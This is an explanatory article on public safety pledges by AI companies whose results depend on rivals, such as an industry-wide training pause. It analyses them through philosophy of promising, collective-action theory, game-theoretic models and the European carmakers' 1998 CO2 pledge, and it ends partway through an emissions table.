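# Pledges by AI firms about results that depend on their rivals

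## What a firm can and cannot promise

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) make public promises about safety. Many concern the company's own work, such as the tests it runs before releasing a model. Others concern outcomes that no company can bring about alone, such as an industry-wide pause in training the most capable models or a safety limit that every developer observes. Promises that depend on competitors predate AI, and carmakers, chip manufacturers, soy traders and banks have all made them. Philosophers, lawyers and economists disagree about what such a promise amounts to and when anyone should believe it.

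A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached at the time. If its chief executive announces, "The industry will pause," the company can decide when its own training runs (the long computations that produce a model) start and stop, but not when its rivals' do. The announcement will turn out false if even one rival continues, even if the company did all it could. It could also turn out true through no action of the company's, for example if a chip shortage stops every rival.

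By July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. The petition urged the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories acknowledged that competitive pressure keeps any individual lab from slowing down on its own.

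### Four undertakings

Pledges can bind a firm in several ways. An own-conduct pledge is a public promise about what the firm will do, whatever others do. A conditional pledge is a promise to act if named rivals act, or for as long as they do. A shared-result pledge is a promise of an outcome that requires several firms to act. A guarantee is a promise to bear a stated cost if an outcome does not occur, even if the firm does not control that outcome.

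| Undertaking | Example | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| Own-conduct pledge | "We will start no new frontier training run before July, whatever other companies do." | The firm starts one in May. |
| Conditional pledge | "We will stop training if our two largest rivals stop, and for as long as they do." | Both rivals stop and the firm trains on. |
| Shared-result pledge | "The industry will pause." | Any developer in the industry trains on. |
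| Guarantee | "If any frontier developer is still training in July, we will pay $1 billion into a public fund." | A developer is still training in July and the firm does not pay. |

A conditional pledge needs a trigger, the event or finding that makes the pledge binding or releases the firm from it. In the example the trigger is the rivals' halt, and their restart releases the firm. (A close relative, the threshold pledge, binds nobody until a stated number or share of firms has signed.)

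Real statements seldom fit the table's categories neatly. "We will work towards an industry-wide pause" sounds like a shared-result pledge, but a firm could keep it by sending a few letters to legislators while every firm keeps training models, so it is an own-conduct pledge about effort. The ambiguity lets a firm take credit for the shared result when it announces the pledge, then say it promised only effort if the result doesn't happen.

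### Promises about other people's conduct

John Searle, an American philosopher of language, gave the classic analysis of promising in *The structure of illocutionary acts* (1969), a chapter of his book *Speech Acts*. He listed nine conditions, each necessary and together sufficient, for a sincere promise without defects. Some apply to speech in general, such as that the speaker and hearer understand the same language. Others are specific to promising. The speaker must say that he will do something in the future. The hearer must prefer that he do it, and the speaker must believe this. It must not be obvious to both of them that he would do it in the normal course of events. He must intend to do it, and intend his words to oblige him to do it.

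Searle requires a person making a promise to say that they themselves will do something. A developer that says "The industry will pause" does not meet this requirement, because most of the acts in question would have to be done by other companies. As Ogleznev (2019) explains in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, Searle's other rules for promising apply only if this requirement is met. The rule that the words count as taking on an obligation therefore does not apply. On this account, the developer has promised at most its own share of the pause.

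A firm's pledge about its own conduct can also fail, usually because it promises something the firm would obviously have done anyway. A developer that pledges not to train a larger model gives the public nothing if it lacks the chips to train one. Detecting such cases requires a baseline, an estimate of what would have happened without the pledge.

Whether a promise must be sincere is more contested. Searle held that an insincere promise is still a promise, and proposed the weaker condition that the speaker intends his words to make him responsible for intending the act. Ogleznev disagrees, and argues that there is no promise without the intention to perform the act. Searle's version is more useful for companies, because it is hard to say what a company with a divided board intended, and his view lets a critic hold the company to its words without finding out. Mendoza objects in *Reply to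 John Searle's Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that even a sincere promise can be defective, since a speaker may fully intend an act that he turns out to be unable to perform.

People sometimes make promises that nobody expects them to keep. Ogleznev reports research by the linguist Inge Egner, who used the Koma of rural Ghana to illustrate this practice in some West African cultures. A guest there may say that he will come to a ceremony when both sides know that he will not. The promise shows that he cares about the relationship, and both sides would lose face if he openly refused. Competing companies may sometimes understand their joint declarations in the same way. But legislators, employees and the public also hear these declarations, without being told that the promises are a courtesy.

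If the announcement is not a promise, it might be a prediction. *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) distinguishes the two by whether the speaker takes any part in the outcome. When observers assess a prediction, they don't consider anything the speaker does, just as a weather forecaster plays no part in whether it rains. A developer does take part in an industry pause, so its announcement combines a promise about itself with a prediction about its rivals. People can ask how the developer knows what its rivals will do, while its promise is backed by its reputation, which suffers if the promise fails.

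Mark Burgess, a computer scientist, proposed promise theory in 2004 as a way to model software whose parts run independently, without central control. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) states its basic rule: "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." *Program Promises* (2008) contains the same restriction. The rule is for building models and makes no moral claim. It requires the modeller to write down every promise that an outcome depends on.

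Burgess writes the content of a conditional promise as *b | c*, "*b*, given *c*". Suppose that developer A tells the public it will pause (*b*) if developer B pauses (*c*). For Burgess, this becomes a promise only once B has also promised A that it will pause, A has undertaken to accept B's pause as the condition, and A has let the public know that it has accepted. If a company announces a conditional pledge in a blog post, but the rival it names has said nothing and the company doesn't say what it would accept as a pause, it has met only the first of these four requirements.

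Burgess is less convincing here on who is responsible when a promise fails. He holds responsible whoever relied on the promise, because that party chose the supplier and should have allowed for failure and lined up others. This suits a customer who can buy the same software service from several companies, but the public cannot get a pause from a second AI industry. The argument has more force against a developer that will pause only if every rival does, since that developer chose terms under which a single holdout releases it from its pledge.

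### Promising as taking a risk

Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a justice of the US Supreme Court, argued that a person can promise something he cannot control. In *Lecture VIII* of *The Common Law* (1881), he disagreed with the Indian Contract Act of 1872, which defined a promise as concerning only the promisor's own conduct. Holmes wrote that a man may promise that it will rain tomorrow, that somebody else will paint a picture, that the other party will receive a hundred bales of cotton, or that he himself will pay a hundred dollars. These cases differ only in how much power he has over the event, which courts do not generally consider. By promising, he takes "the risk of the event, within certain defined limits", and he pays damages if it does not occur, whether or not he could have brought it about.

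On Holmes's account of contract, a developer can sensibly promise that "the industry will pause" if someone can collect damages when it doesn't. But such a contract needs consideration, something the other side gives in exchange for the promise, and a public statement normally involves no such exchange. The developer has then assured everyone of a pause without taking any legal risk.

A firm can fill the gap with a guarantee that a court would enforce, with a stated sum and someone entitled to receive it. The sum matters because, in Holmes's view, a promisor answers only for the risks he fairly accepted. In his example, a carrier fails to deliver saw-mill machinery from Liverpool to Vancouver's Island. The carrier would probably not owe the cost of hiring other machinery during the delay, even if he knew that replacements had to come from England. The losses from an AI race that nobody stopped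 would be far harder to trace than those of an idle mill, so a firm that offers to "take responsibility" without naming a sum has accepted very little.

The obvious objection to Holmes is that he lets people buy their way out of promises. According to *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law*, he held as early as 1872 that a contracting party has, strictly speaking, no duty to perform, only a duty to pay damages if he does not. A rich developer that had guaranteed only a small payment could treat it as a fee for carrying on. A guarantee also doesn't make the result certain. Burgess is referring to certainty when he writes that guarantees are impossible, and Holmes could agree with him, because someone who promises rain can't influence the weather and only takes on the loss if it stays dry.

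Holmes confined his argument to law. He allowed that the moral obligation of a promise may extend only to what the promisor can control, except where the other party does not know that limit and the promisor misrepresents it. That exception covers an AI developer that lets a government believe it can get its rivals to cooperate when it cannot. The developer has done something wrong even if nobody can sue.

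### Binding each other

A promise is normally made to someone in particular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts the duty not to harm, which people owe to everyone, with promissory obligations, which they owe only to those they promised. Ogleznev, citing the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, writes that only the promisee can release the promisor. A pledge to "the public" has no promisee who could do this, so a firm that wants to be released if its rivals defect has to write that condition into the pledge at the start, as a trigger.

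Gilbert's better-known idea is the joint commitment. Two people who set out on a walk together have each shown they are ready to do so, and from then on neither can cancel the arrangement alone. If one leaves without a word, the other has standing to complain, although neither said "I promise". Gilbert argued on similar grounds that an agreement is more than an exchange of promises. When two people exchange separate promises, one person's breach does not by itself free the other, whereas in an agreement each obligation depends on the other.

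When four chief executives each declare on the same stage that their company will pause, they make four separate pledges about their own companies' conduct. They come closer to a joint commitment if they sign one text under which no company may leave without the consent of the others. Each company then owes its pause to the other three, which can complain of a breach on their own behalf. Gilbert's account explains who wrongs whom when a company leaves, but it gives that company no new motive to stay.

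### Whether the others' refusal is an excuse

Suppose the frontier developers ought to pause together, but most of them refuse. In *Excused by the unwillingness of others?* (2012), the political philosopher Robert Goodin asked whether such a refusal excuses someone who then also does nothing.

The excuse has considerable merit. Nobody can have a duty to do the impossible, and no single company can pause an industry. If one company pauses alone, it may achieve nothing, because customers and researchers move to rivals, training continues elsewhere, and the company that cared most about safety loses its lead. According to Axios, American developers and policymakers fear that a lab or country that slows down alone risks commercial and strategic defeat.

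The objection to this reasoning is that every firm can use it. If five developers are all unwilling, each can point to the other four, and all five fail to do what they ought although none has done wrong. Goodin regards this as unacceptable, because being unwilling to perform a duty does not release anyone from it, even when several parties cite each other's unwillingness. A wider convention in ethics supports him. *Non-ideal accessibility* notes that moral philosophers tend to define what a person "can" do generously, for example as ability plus opportunity, regardless of how likely the person is to do it. By that definition, a board that is able to halt its own training runs tomorrow can do so, even if it never would. The paper suggests that philosophers define "can" this way mainly because they don't want to let people off too easily.

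Goodin's answer is that the refusal of others excuses a party only if it is genuinely willing to play its part if they play theirs. This seems right, but genuine willingness is hard to identify, because willing and unwilling developers behave alike while their rivals are racing. A conditional pledge puts willingness on record, but a firm gives up almost nothing by signing one at that stage, and a firm that expects its rivals never to stop can sign without meaning it. A developer gives better evidence if it pays now for the means to prove a future pause, or argues for a law that would bind it along with everyone else, because it gives up something that an unwilling firm would rather keep. Even for a willing firm, the excuse covers only the joint pause, and not measures worth taking alone, such as testing its own models or protecting them from theft.

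### Why willing firms still fail

A group can fail even when every member would gain from success. Mancur Olson, an American economist, explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). If everyone enjoys a shared result whether or not they helped to produce it, each member does best by letting the others contribute, which economists call free-riding. The problem is worse in larger groups, because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit and the others are less likely to notice who held back. Olson concluded that large groups need either coercion or a reward that only contributors receive. In a very small group, one member may gain so much that it produces the result by itself. In an intermediate group, no member would act alone but each can see what the others do, and Olson thought the outcome was uncertain.

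The frontier developers look like a group of that middle size, though the size depends on which developers are included. If a pause must cover developers in China as well as the United States, and also the makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the group grows and its members can see less of what the others are doing.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist, collected cases in which people had overcome the problem without a government to force them. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes how the fishers of Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for the fishing sites along their coast and then moved from site to site in a fixed rotation. Enforcement took little effort, because a fisher who took a good site out of turn would be caught by the one whose turn it was. In the long-lived arrangements she studied, the members knew who belonged, they or people answerable to them kept watch,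 and penalties began small and rose with repeated offences. People followed the rules as long as most others did, so each had in effect made a conditional pledge and could check whether the rest were keeping theirs.

Ostrom's cases show that free-riding is not inevitable, but it is less clear how much hope they offer AI developers. Fishers can see one another's boats, but rivals cannot easily observe a training run inside a data centre. Many of the communities she studied also had generations to adjust their rules, whereas a lead in AI can change hands within months.

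Watching each other helps only if the parties will still have reason to keep their pledges when they are tempted to break them. A pledge that meets this condition is credible. Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote on bargaining and nuclear strategy, made credibility the central subject of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His general answer was that people gain it by giving up some of their own freedom. He imagined a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go but fears that the victim will talk to the police. The victim's promise of silence is worthless because he will have good reason to break it once he is free. He can make it believable by confessing to a crime, or by committing one in front of the kidnapper, who could then use it to ruin him if he talked. Schelling made the same point about corporations, which benefit from having the right to be sued because nobody would otherwise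 lend them money or sign contracts with them.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this tradition to the question of how the United States could reassure other countries that it would not use powerful AI against them. They distinguish measures that increase the penalty for breaking one's word, which the literature calls tying hands, from measures that make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. Public promises are of the first kind, because breaking them damages a reputation. Patell and Guest write about states, but the two weaknesses they see also apply to firms. The gains from breaking a promise may grow to outweigh a penalty that once looked large, and the people in charge may change, or change their minds. A developer's pledge would have to hold under a new chief executive and when the next model is worth much more. Damage to reputation is also an uncertain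 penalty for a company, because its shareholders might well be pleased if it broke a pause and pulled ahead.

### Four questions to put to every case

The same four questions apply to any pledge about a shared result, whether it concerns car emissions, soybeans or AI.

1. Who controls the result? For "the industry will pause" the answer is every developer able to train a frontier model, including some that may never have heard of the pledge. A pledge becomes easier to judge once the firm has separated its own part from that of its rivals.

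2. Can outsiders observe the trigger? Burgess assumes in his models that no agent can see into another. Competing companies are close to that condition, since each keeps its training plans secret. A trigger such as "when our rivals slow down" needs a measure of slowing and somebody with access to take it.

3. What does a breach cost, and who pays? The cost may be damages, a fine, lost customers or some embarrassment. It should be set against the gain from breaking the pledge at the moment of greatest temptation, which may come years after the signing.

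4. Who judges? In promise theory an agent can usually assess only the promises in which it is involved, as *Program Promises* notes, and for a pledge among competitors that leaves the competitors. Each of them has an interest in the verdict. A firm that alone decides whether its rivals have met the trigger can release itself from its own pledge whenever it likes.

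## When a conditional pledge changes a rival's choice

Suppose a developer announces that it will pause training if its main rival does. The announcement will change the rival's choice only if the rival believes it and would then rather pause than race ahead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, treats these two conditions as separate problems, and two small games show why.

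### Two games

Two firms each decide whether to pause or race, without first seeing the other's decision. The payoffs are illustrative, and each firm prefers higher numbers.

| What the firms do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both race | 1 each | 2 each |
| Only one races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the pauser | 3 for the racer, 0 for the pauser |

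In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if the rival pauses, and 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. Both firms therefore race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused.

In the assurance game, each firm does best by doing what its rival does. If a firm thinks its rival will pause with probability *p*, pausing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pausing is better when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, so the firm should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause.

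Suppose one firm announces that it will pause, with nothing to back up its words. In the prisoner's dilemma, the announcement is useless because the rival will race whether or not it believes the announcement, and will collect 4 if the announcer does pause. In the assurance game, the announcement can help. A rival that thinks a pause is 50% likely will race, but it will pause if the announcement raises its estimate to 70%. The announcer then has no reason to go back on its word.

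Even in the assurance game, a firm's announcement that it will pause is weak evidence that it will. Robert Aumann, a game theorist, pointed out in 1990 that in some games of this kind, a player who does not intend to cooperate still gains if the other player cooperates. Here, a firm that has already decided to race gets 3 if its rival pauses and 2 if its rival races, so it also has a reason to announce a pause.

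Axios calls the AI slowdown a classic prisoner's dilemma, but a firm that slows down alone also loses out in an assurance game. Telling the two games apart requires knowing what a developer would do if it were certain that its rivals had stopped. A developer that mainly fears the technology might stop too, while one that sees a chance of a decisive lead would keep going. If one firm has the payoffs of the assurance game and its rival has those of the prisoner's dilemma, the rival races regardless, and the first firm races once it realises this.

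Alexander Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses a thought experiment to distinguish free-riding from a lack of assurance. He imagines people who would never knowingly free-ride but don't know that their neighbours feel the same way. Each expects the others to do nothing and doesn't want to waste effort, so nobody contributes. Learning that their neighbours are also willing would be enough to get these people to contribute, but it would not change the behaviour of people who want to free-ride.

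A conditional pledge can work even in the prisoner's dilemma, if it is binding. Suppose firm A is bound to copy firm B's decision and can see that decision before making its own. B can no longer race alone. It gets 3 if both pause and 1 if both race, so it pauses. An equally binding pledge by A to pause unconditionally would fail, because B would race and get 4 rather than 3.

B has to pause first, however, and gets 0 if A then breaks its word. If B thinks A will keep its word with probability *q*, B's expected payoff is 3*q* from pausing and 1 from racing, so B should pause if *q* is greater than one-third. With these payoffs, a conditional pledge can change a rival's choice even if the rival is far from certain that it will be kept, as long as A responds before B can profit from racing.

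### How quickly rivals must catch a cheat

In practice, firms learn what their rivals have done only after a delay. Suppose the two firms play the prisoner's dilemma every month, with no fixed end. Each pauses until it finds that the other has raced, then races for good. A firm that races first gets 4 a month for the *d* months before its rival detects it, and 1 a month from then on.

Let δ (delta) be the weight that a firm gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 next month is worth 2.7 now. Over all future months, the two courses are worth:

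- Pausing throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Cheating until detection: (4 − 3δ^*d*)/(1 − δ)

Pausing is at least as good if 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ^*d*, which simplifies to δ^*d* ≥ 1/3. At δ = 0.9 the pause holds if detection takes at most 10 months, and at δ = 0.8 if it takes at most 4. If rivals learned of a secret training run only when the finished model came out, six months after the run began, a firm with a δ of 0.9 would still be deterred, but one with a δ of 0.8 would not.

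A firm's δ can be low because it expects the race to end soon, as well as because it is impatient. If a firm values next month's income at 99% of this month's, but sees a 10% chance each month that somebody will win the race, its effective δ is about 0.89. Developers who expect a decisive breakthrough soon therefore have less reason to keep a pledge, although they may have the most reason to want one.

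The 1/3 in the formula is the monthly gain from cheating (4 − 3) divided by the gap between the payoffs from racing alone and racing together (4 − 1). If a lone racer got 9 instead of 4, the fraction would rise to 6/8, and at δ = 0.9 rivals would have to catch a cheat within 2 months. Inspections that were fast enough when firms signed a pledge may therefore be too slow once a lead is worth more.

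A published end date also gives both firms a reason to break a pause early. In the final month, neither firm can punish the other later for cheating, so both race. Since both will race in the final month anyway, neither gains by holding back the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. People don't always reason this far ahead, but firms would do better to tie the end of a pause to a finding than to a date known in advance.

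False alarms weaken the arrangement too. If a firm wrongly concludes that its rival has cheated, it starts racing, the rival responds, and a pause that both were keeping ends. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the pause has only a 54% chance of lasting a year without one. False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because a firm has less to lose if the pause may soon collapse anyway. The weight δ in the formula becomes δ × 0.95, and at δ = 0.9 the longest tolerable detection time drops from 10 months to 7.

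Firms can limit the damage by racing for a fixed period after a suspected breach and then pausing again. At δ = 0.9, if rivals catch a cheat after one month, one month of racing cancels the gain from cheating. If detection takes five months, the punishment must also last five. Faster detection therefore allows shorter punishments, so a mistaken accusation does less harm.

### More than two firms

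A pledge about a shared result also becomes less reliable as the number of firms grows. Suppose a developer has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to comply. The chance that all four comply is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. With nine such rivals, it is about 39%. For a 90% chance that all four comply, each would have to be more than 97% likely to do so.

Suppose also that the pause fails if even one rival races, so that the payoffs of the assurance game apply to the rivals as a group. The 66% chance that all of them pause is just below the two-thirds that the developer needs, so it should race, even though it trusts each rival individually. The rivals may be making the same calculation about the developer.

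Independence is a strong assumption, since AI developers read the same news and watch one another. If the same events would make all four comply or all four refuse, the chance of a complete pause could be as high as 90%. If no two would ever refuse at the same time, it could be as low as 60%. A pledge that ties the firms' decisions together can therefore make a joint pause more likely without making any single firm more trustworthy.

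### "I pause if you pause"

If two firms try to tie their decisions together by both signing the clause "I pause if you pause," they can keep their word either by both pausing or by both racing, because if both race, neither firm's condition is met. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows that two promises to match the other player in a prisoner's dilemma allow either outcome. Rewording the clause as "I pause unless you race" doesn't help, since two firms that are already racing can keep racing without breaking it.

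Other pairs of conditional promises cannot both be kept. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, two shops each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. No two prices can satisfy both advertisements. Similarly, two AI developers that each promised to spend 10% more on safety than the other could not both keep their promises.

Developers that want to pause can solve the matching problem by agreeing to start at the same time, for example with the pledge "We both stop at noon on 1 March, and each of us stays stopped while the other does." One firm can also pause unconditionally for a month and then match its rival, although it loses a month of development if the rival doesn't follow.

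AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks AI companies' safety commitments, recommends conditional commitments for measures that would be good if every frontier lab took them but burdensome and ineffective for one lab alone. It recommends that a lab commit to act if it gets assurance that all the others will too, and that the lab explain how it could get that assurance.

Kalai and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which each party's commitment depends on what the other party has committed to, not on what it ends up doing. In their example of a divorce, each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, a tough one or none. Tough lawyers are always aggressive, while flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, they reach a cooperative settlement, and neither can gain by switching. Hiring a flexible lawyer also never leaves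 a spouse worse off than hiring a tough one or going without.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) had already described a version in which computer programs make the choice. Each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before acting. If both submit a program that cooperates when the two texts are identical and defects otherwise, each player earns 3 under the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma above. A player who submits anything different gets at most 1, because the rival's program then defects. The players thus cooperate even though they play only once and cannot punish a cheat in later rounds.

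For companies, the closest equivalent is a single text with the clause "This pledge takes effect when our rival has signed the same text." Anyone can check whether both companies have signed it, which is much easier than checking whether both have stopped training. But unlike a program, which does what its text specifies, a company can sign and then change its mind. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their devices are mathematical constructs and may not be natural in real life. Their theorem and Tennenholtz's also leave both companies racing as a possible outcome, so a suitable device makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

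### Thresholds, refunds and bonuses

A threshold pledge lets larger groups use the common text, since nobody has to act until enough firms have signed. Economists have studied the idea mainly through assurance contracts, in which people offer to contribute to something they all want and owe nothing if the total offered is too low.

Tabarrok describes a town that must build a dike to hold back a flood. Someone who works on the dike gains 900 if the others work too, and loses 100 if they don't. Someone who stays at home gains 950 if the others build the dike. If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people have come to the town hall, nobody risks losing 100, but someone who stays at home still gains more if enough others turn up. If the mayor instead requires everyone to agree before work starts, one refusal stops the project, so nobody can lose 100 or gain 950.

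The townspeople may still all stay at home. If each expects someone else to refuse, none has a reason to walk to the town hall, and the expectation proves correct. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, had argued that sensible people would avoid this outcome. In their example, two neighbours each value a streetlight at 0.6, the light costs 1, and the collector refunds all contributions if they fall short. Neither neighbour would pay the full cost alone, so if both give nothing, neither can gain by changing their own contribution. Giving nothing is therefore an equilibrium. But neither has a reason to offer more than 0.6, and once both see this, each knows that any offer below 0.4 is too small to secure the light. Each therefore offers more, and they get the light.

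The argument assumes that each neighbour knows what the light is worth to the other. Bagnoli and Lipman acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and that without it people may contribute too little. AI developers know much less about how their rivals value a pause, and each has a reason to hide how much it values one.

A second difficulty arises when the shared result comes in degrees. Suppose two neighbours each value a first streetlight at 1 and a second at 0.7, and one light costs 1 and two cost 2.3. Both lights together are worth their cost. But if the neighbours raise 2.3, at least one of them has given more than 1. That neighbour could save 1 by giving 1 less, and would lose only a second light worth 0.7 to them. Bagnoli and Lipman's solution is to collect money for one light at a time and stop at the first round that falls short. A slowdown in AI also comes in degrees, so a firm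 could trim its own share and still enjoy most of the benefit. The streetlight example suggests that firms should agree to slow down in steps, and stop if a step fails.

Tabarrok's own proposal, the dominant assurance contract, removes the pessimistic outcome. A promoter offers everyone a contract that takes effect if a stated number sign. If too few do, the promoter pays a bonus to each person who signed. In an example from Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017), someone would pay $80 towards a good worth $100 to him. If everyone else signs, he gains $20 by signing, and if the others don't, he gets the bonus, so he should sign whatever he expects them to do.

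In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose two firms can sign a pause that binds them only if both sign, and that they race otherwise. If its rival signs, a firm gets 3 by signing and 1 by refusing. If its rival refuses, the firm gets 1 either way, so even a small drawback to signing could deter it. If the promoter offers a bonus of 0.5 to a firm that signs alone, that firm gets 1.5 instead of 1, so each firm has a reason to sign whatever its rival does. The bonus acts as a guarantee, and the promoter pays nothing if the pause takes effect.

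A conditional pledge works cleanly only if every party must sign. If a pause among five developers takes effect with four signatures, each would rather be the one that doesn't sign and keeps racing while the others stop. In Tabarrok's model, exactly the required number sign and the good is still produced, but one developer outside a pause could undo much of the pause's value. If all five must sign, any one of them can block the pause.

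The promoter also needs to know how much people value the good. When Tabarrok drops the assumption that the promoter knows this, success becomes uncertain. In one version, with a large group whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and one, the most profitable contract succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. An essay on the website LessWrong, *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, argues that such contracts are therefore unlikely to raise much money in realistic conditions.

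The experimental evidence is more favourable. According to Cato Unbound, the economists Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas tested these contracts in 2017 and found that they increased the provision of public goods. Tabarrok writes in Marginal Revolution's *Dominant Assurance Contract aka Refund Bonus Explainer* (2026) that his further laboratory work with them shows that refund bonuses work. He is not a neutral judge, because he invented the mechanism. Nobody has yet offered AI developers a bonus large enough to matter compared with the value of a frontier model.

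### Experiments on conditional cooperation

The games above assume that everyone pursues their own payoff. Many people are willing to give something up if others do, and Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, measured how many. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens worth real money. Students could keep their tokens or put them into a joint project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so contributing one token earned the group 1.6 but left the contributor 0.6 worse off.

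Each student first chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give. Each then filled in a table with 21 entries, stating how much they would give for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. A die roll picked one student in each group whose table would count, while the other three gave their initial contributions. The students played only once, so they could not build a reputation.

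Of the 44 students, 22 gave more when others gave more. Thirteen, or about 30%, gave nothing whatever the others gave. Another six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more. Only four students matched the others exactly, and the conditional cooperators usually gave somewhat less than the average they were responding to.

Fischbacher and colleagues concluded that cooperation would tend to decay if such people played repeatedly. For example, a group might have one student who never gives anything and three who always match the average of what the others gave in the previous round. If the three start at 10 tokens, each sees an average of 6.7 and gives that in the next round, then 4.4, then 3, even though none of the three wanted giving to fall. A conditional pledge among AI developers could unravel in the same way if one does nothing and the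 others adjust their effort to the average. But companies, unlike the anonymous first-year students, know who their rivals are and can single out the one that isn't contributing.

If everyone adjusts to everyone else, it may help to negotiate one common level instead of separate promises. Shortly before the 2015 Paris climate conference, David MacKay, Peter Cramton, Axel Ockenfels and Steven Stoft argued in *Price carbon — I will if you will* (*Nature*, 2015) that countries should negotiate a common carbon price, which each would accept on condition that the others did. Their reason was that pledges each country chooses for itself do little to encourage cooperation.

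The payoffs in the Zurich experiment show why a common minimum could help. A student who gives one more token alone loses 0.6. If all four give one more, each gains 0.6, because each gives 1 and receives 1.6. A student negotiating a common minimum therefore has a selfish reason to propose a high one, as long as it binds the others too.

Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, tested the idea in a laboratory. According to *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, groups of four paid participants in differing situations negotiated a binding contract over a computer network about how much each would contribute to a public good. The instructions never mentioned climate change. Some groups negotiated individual commitments, as countries did for the Paris Agreement. Others negotiated either a complex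 set of common commitments like those of the Kyoto Protocol or a single minimum contribution for everyone. The uniform minimum worked substantially better than either alternative.

Ockenfels helped write both the 2015 argument and the experiment, so a replication by researchers with no stake in the proposal would be valuable. The laboratory contract was binding, so participants could not sign a high minimum and then ignore it. For AI developers, the result supports negotiating a common rule, such as a single ceiling on the computing power used in a training run, over letting each company write its own pledge. Developers would still need a way to enforce the ceiling.

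## Two industry emission targets: European cars and semiconductors

A common target can bind each firm separately or only the group. European carmakers and the world's main chip makers both chose group targets. In July 1998 the carmakers pledged to lower the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of their new cars, and in April 1999 the chip makers pledged to cut their emissions of some especially potent greenhouse gases. Trade associations made both pledges and published no share for any one company. The carmakers missed their target, while the chip makers beat theirs by a wide margin.

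### What the carmakers promised

In 1995 new cars in the European Union (EU) emitted an average of 186 g of CO2 per kilometre. EU governments wanted 120 g by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. The European Parliament called for legal limits, but the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, negotiated with the European Automobile Manufacturers Association (ACEA) instead. In an annex to the Commission's *Implementing the Community Strategy to Reduce CO2 Emissions from Cars* (1998), ACEA "commits to achieve a target of 140 g CO2/km by 2008" for the average of its members' new-car sales in the EU, about 25% less than in 1995.

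ACEA had pledged a result, but its eleven carmakers, which ranged from Fiat and Renault to Porsche and Rolls-Royce, agreed only "to make every endeavour to contribute" to the association's goals. ACEA's president could sign on its behalf, but the text gave him no power to tell a member which cars to build and set no penalty for a member that fell behind.

The public would not learn which makers had fallen behind either. Under ACEA's terms, the Commission's official reports could not mention individual companies' results, because this might distort competition. A maker with a bad figure might indeed have lost customers, but that was one of the few pressures that could have reached a single company. Without it, makers had plenty of room to free-ride. A maker with 5% of ACEA's sales that cut its own average by 10 g would bear the whole cost but lower the joint average by only 0.5 g.

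ACEA also named several conditions outside its control. Low-sulphur fuel had to be on sale across the EU, because the exhaust systems of the new fuel-efficient engines needed it. Carmakers outside ACEA had to commit to equivalent emission cuts for the cars they sold in the EU. Governments had to avoid hampering the spread of direct-injection petrol and diesel engines, which ACEA hoped to fit to up to 90% of new cars.

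The pledge had no clear trigger, although its condition about rivals made it look like a conditional pledge. If the conditions failed, or if the pledge harmed the industry's employment or competitive position, ACEA and the European Commission would review the situation and make adjustments "in good faith". The Commission saw no reason to expect the conditions to fail, and welcomed ACEA's decision not to wait for deals with the Japanese and Korean makers.

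In its *Commission Recommendation on the reduction of CO2 emissions from passenger cars* (1999), the European Commission threatened to propose a law if ACEA missed the 2008 target or made too little progress towards it, unless the causes lay outside ACEA's responsibility. ACEA's president, Bernd Pischetsrieder, wrote in *CO2 emissions from cars*, a joint brochure by the Commission and ACEA, that the voluntary approach would achieve environmental goals more quickly than other means.

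### The result in 2008

The Japanese and Korean makers' associations, JAMA and KAMA, adopted similar pledges in 1999, according to a proposal published by the Council of the European Union. Their deadline was 2009. The European Commission's *Monitoring the CO2 emissions from new passenger cars in the EU* (2010) gives the averages for all three groups, in grams per kilometre.

| Year | ACEA | JAMA | KAMA | All new cars |
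|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 170.4 | 180.9 | 185.5 | 172.2 |
| 2001 | 168.2 | 177.9 | 186.8 | 169.7 |
| 2002 | 165.6 | 174.9 | 184.7 | 167.2 |
| 2003 | 163.7 | 173.3 | 180.0 | 165.5 |
| 2004 | 161.8 | 170.9 | 168.7 | 163.4 |
| 2005 | 161.1 | 167.4 | 167.8 | 162.4 |
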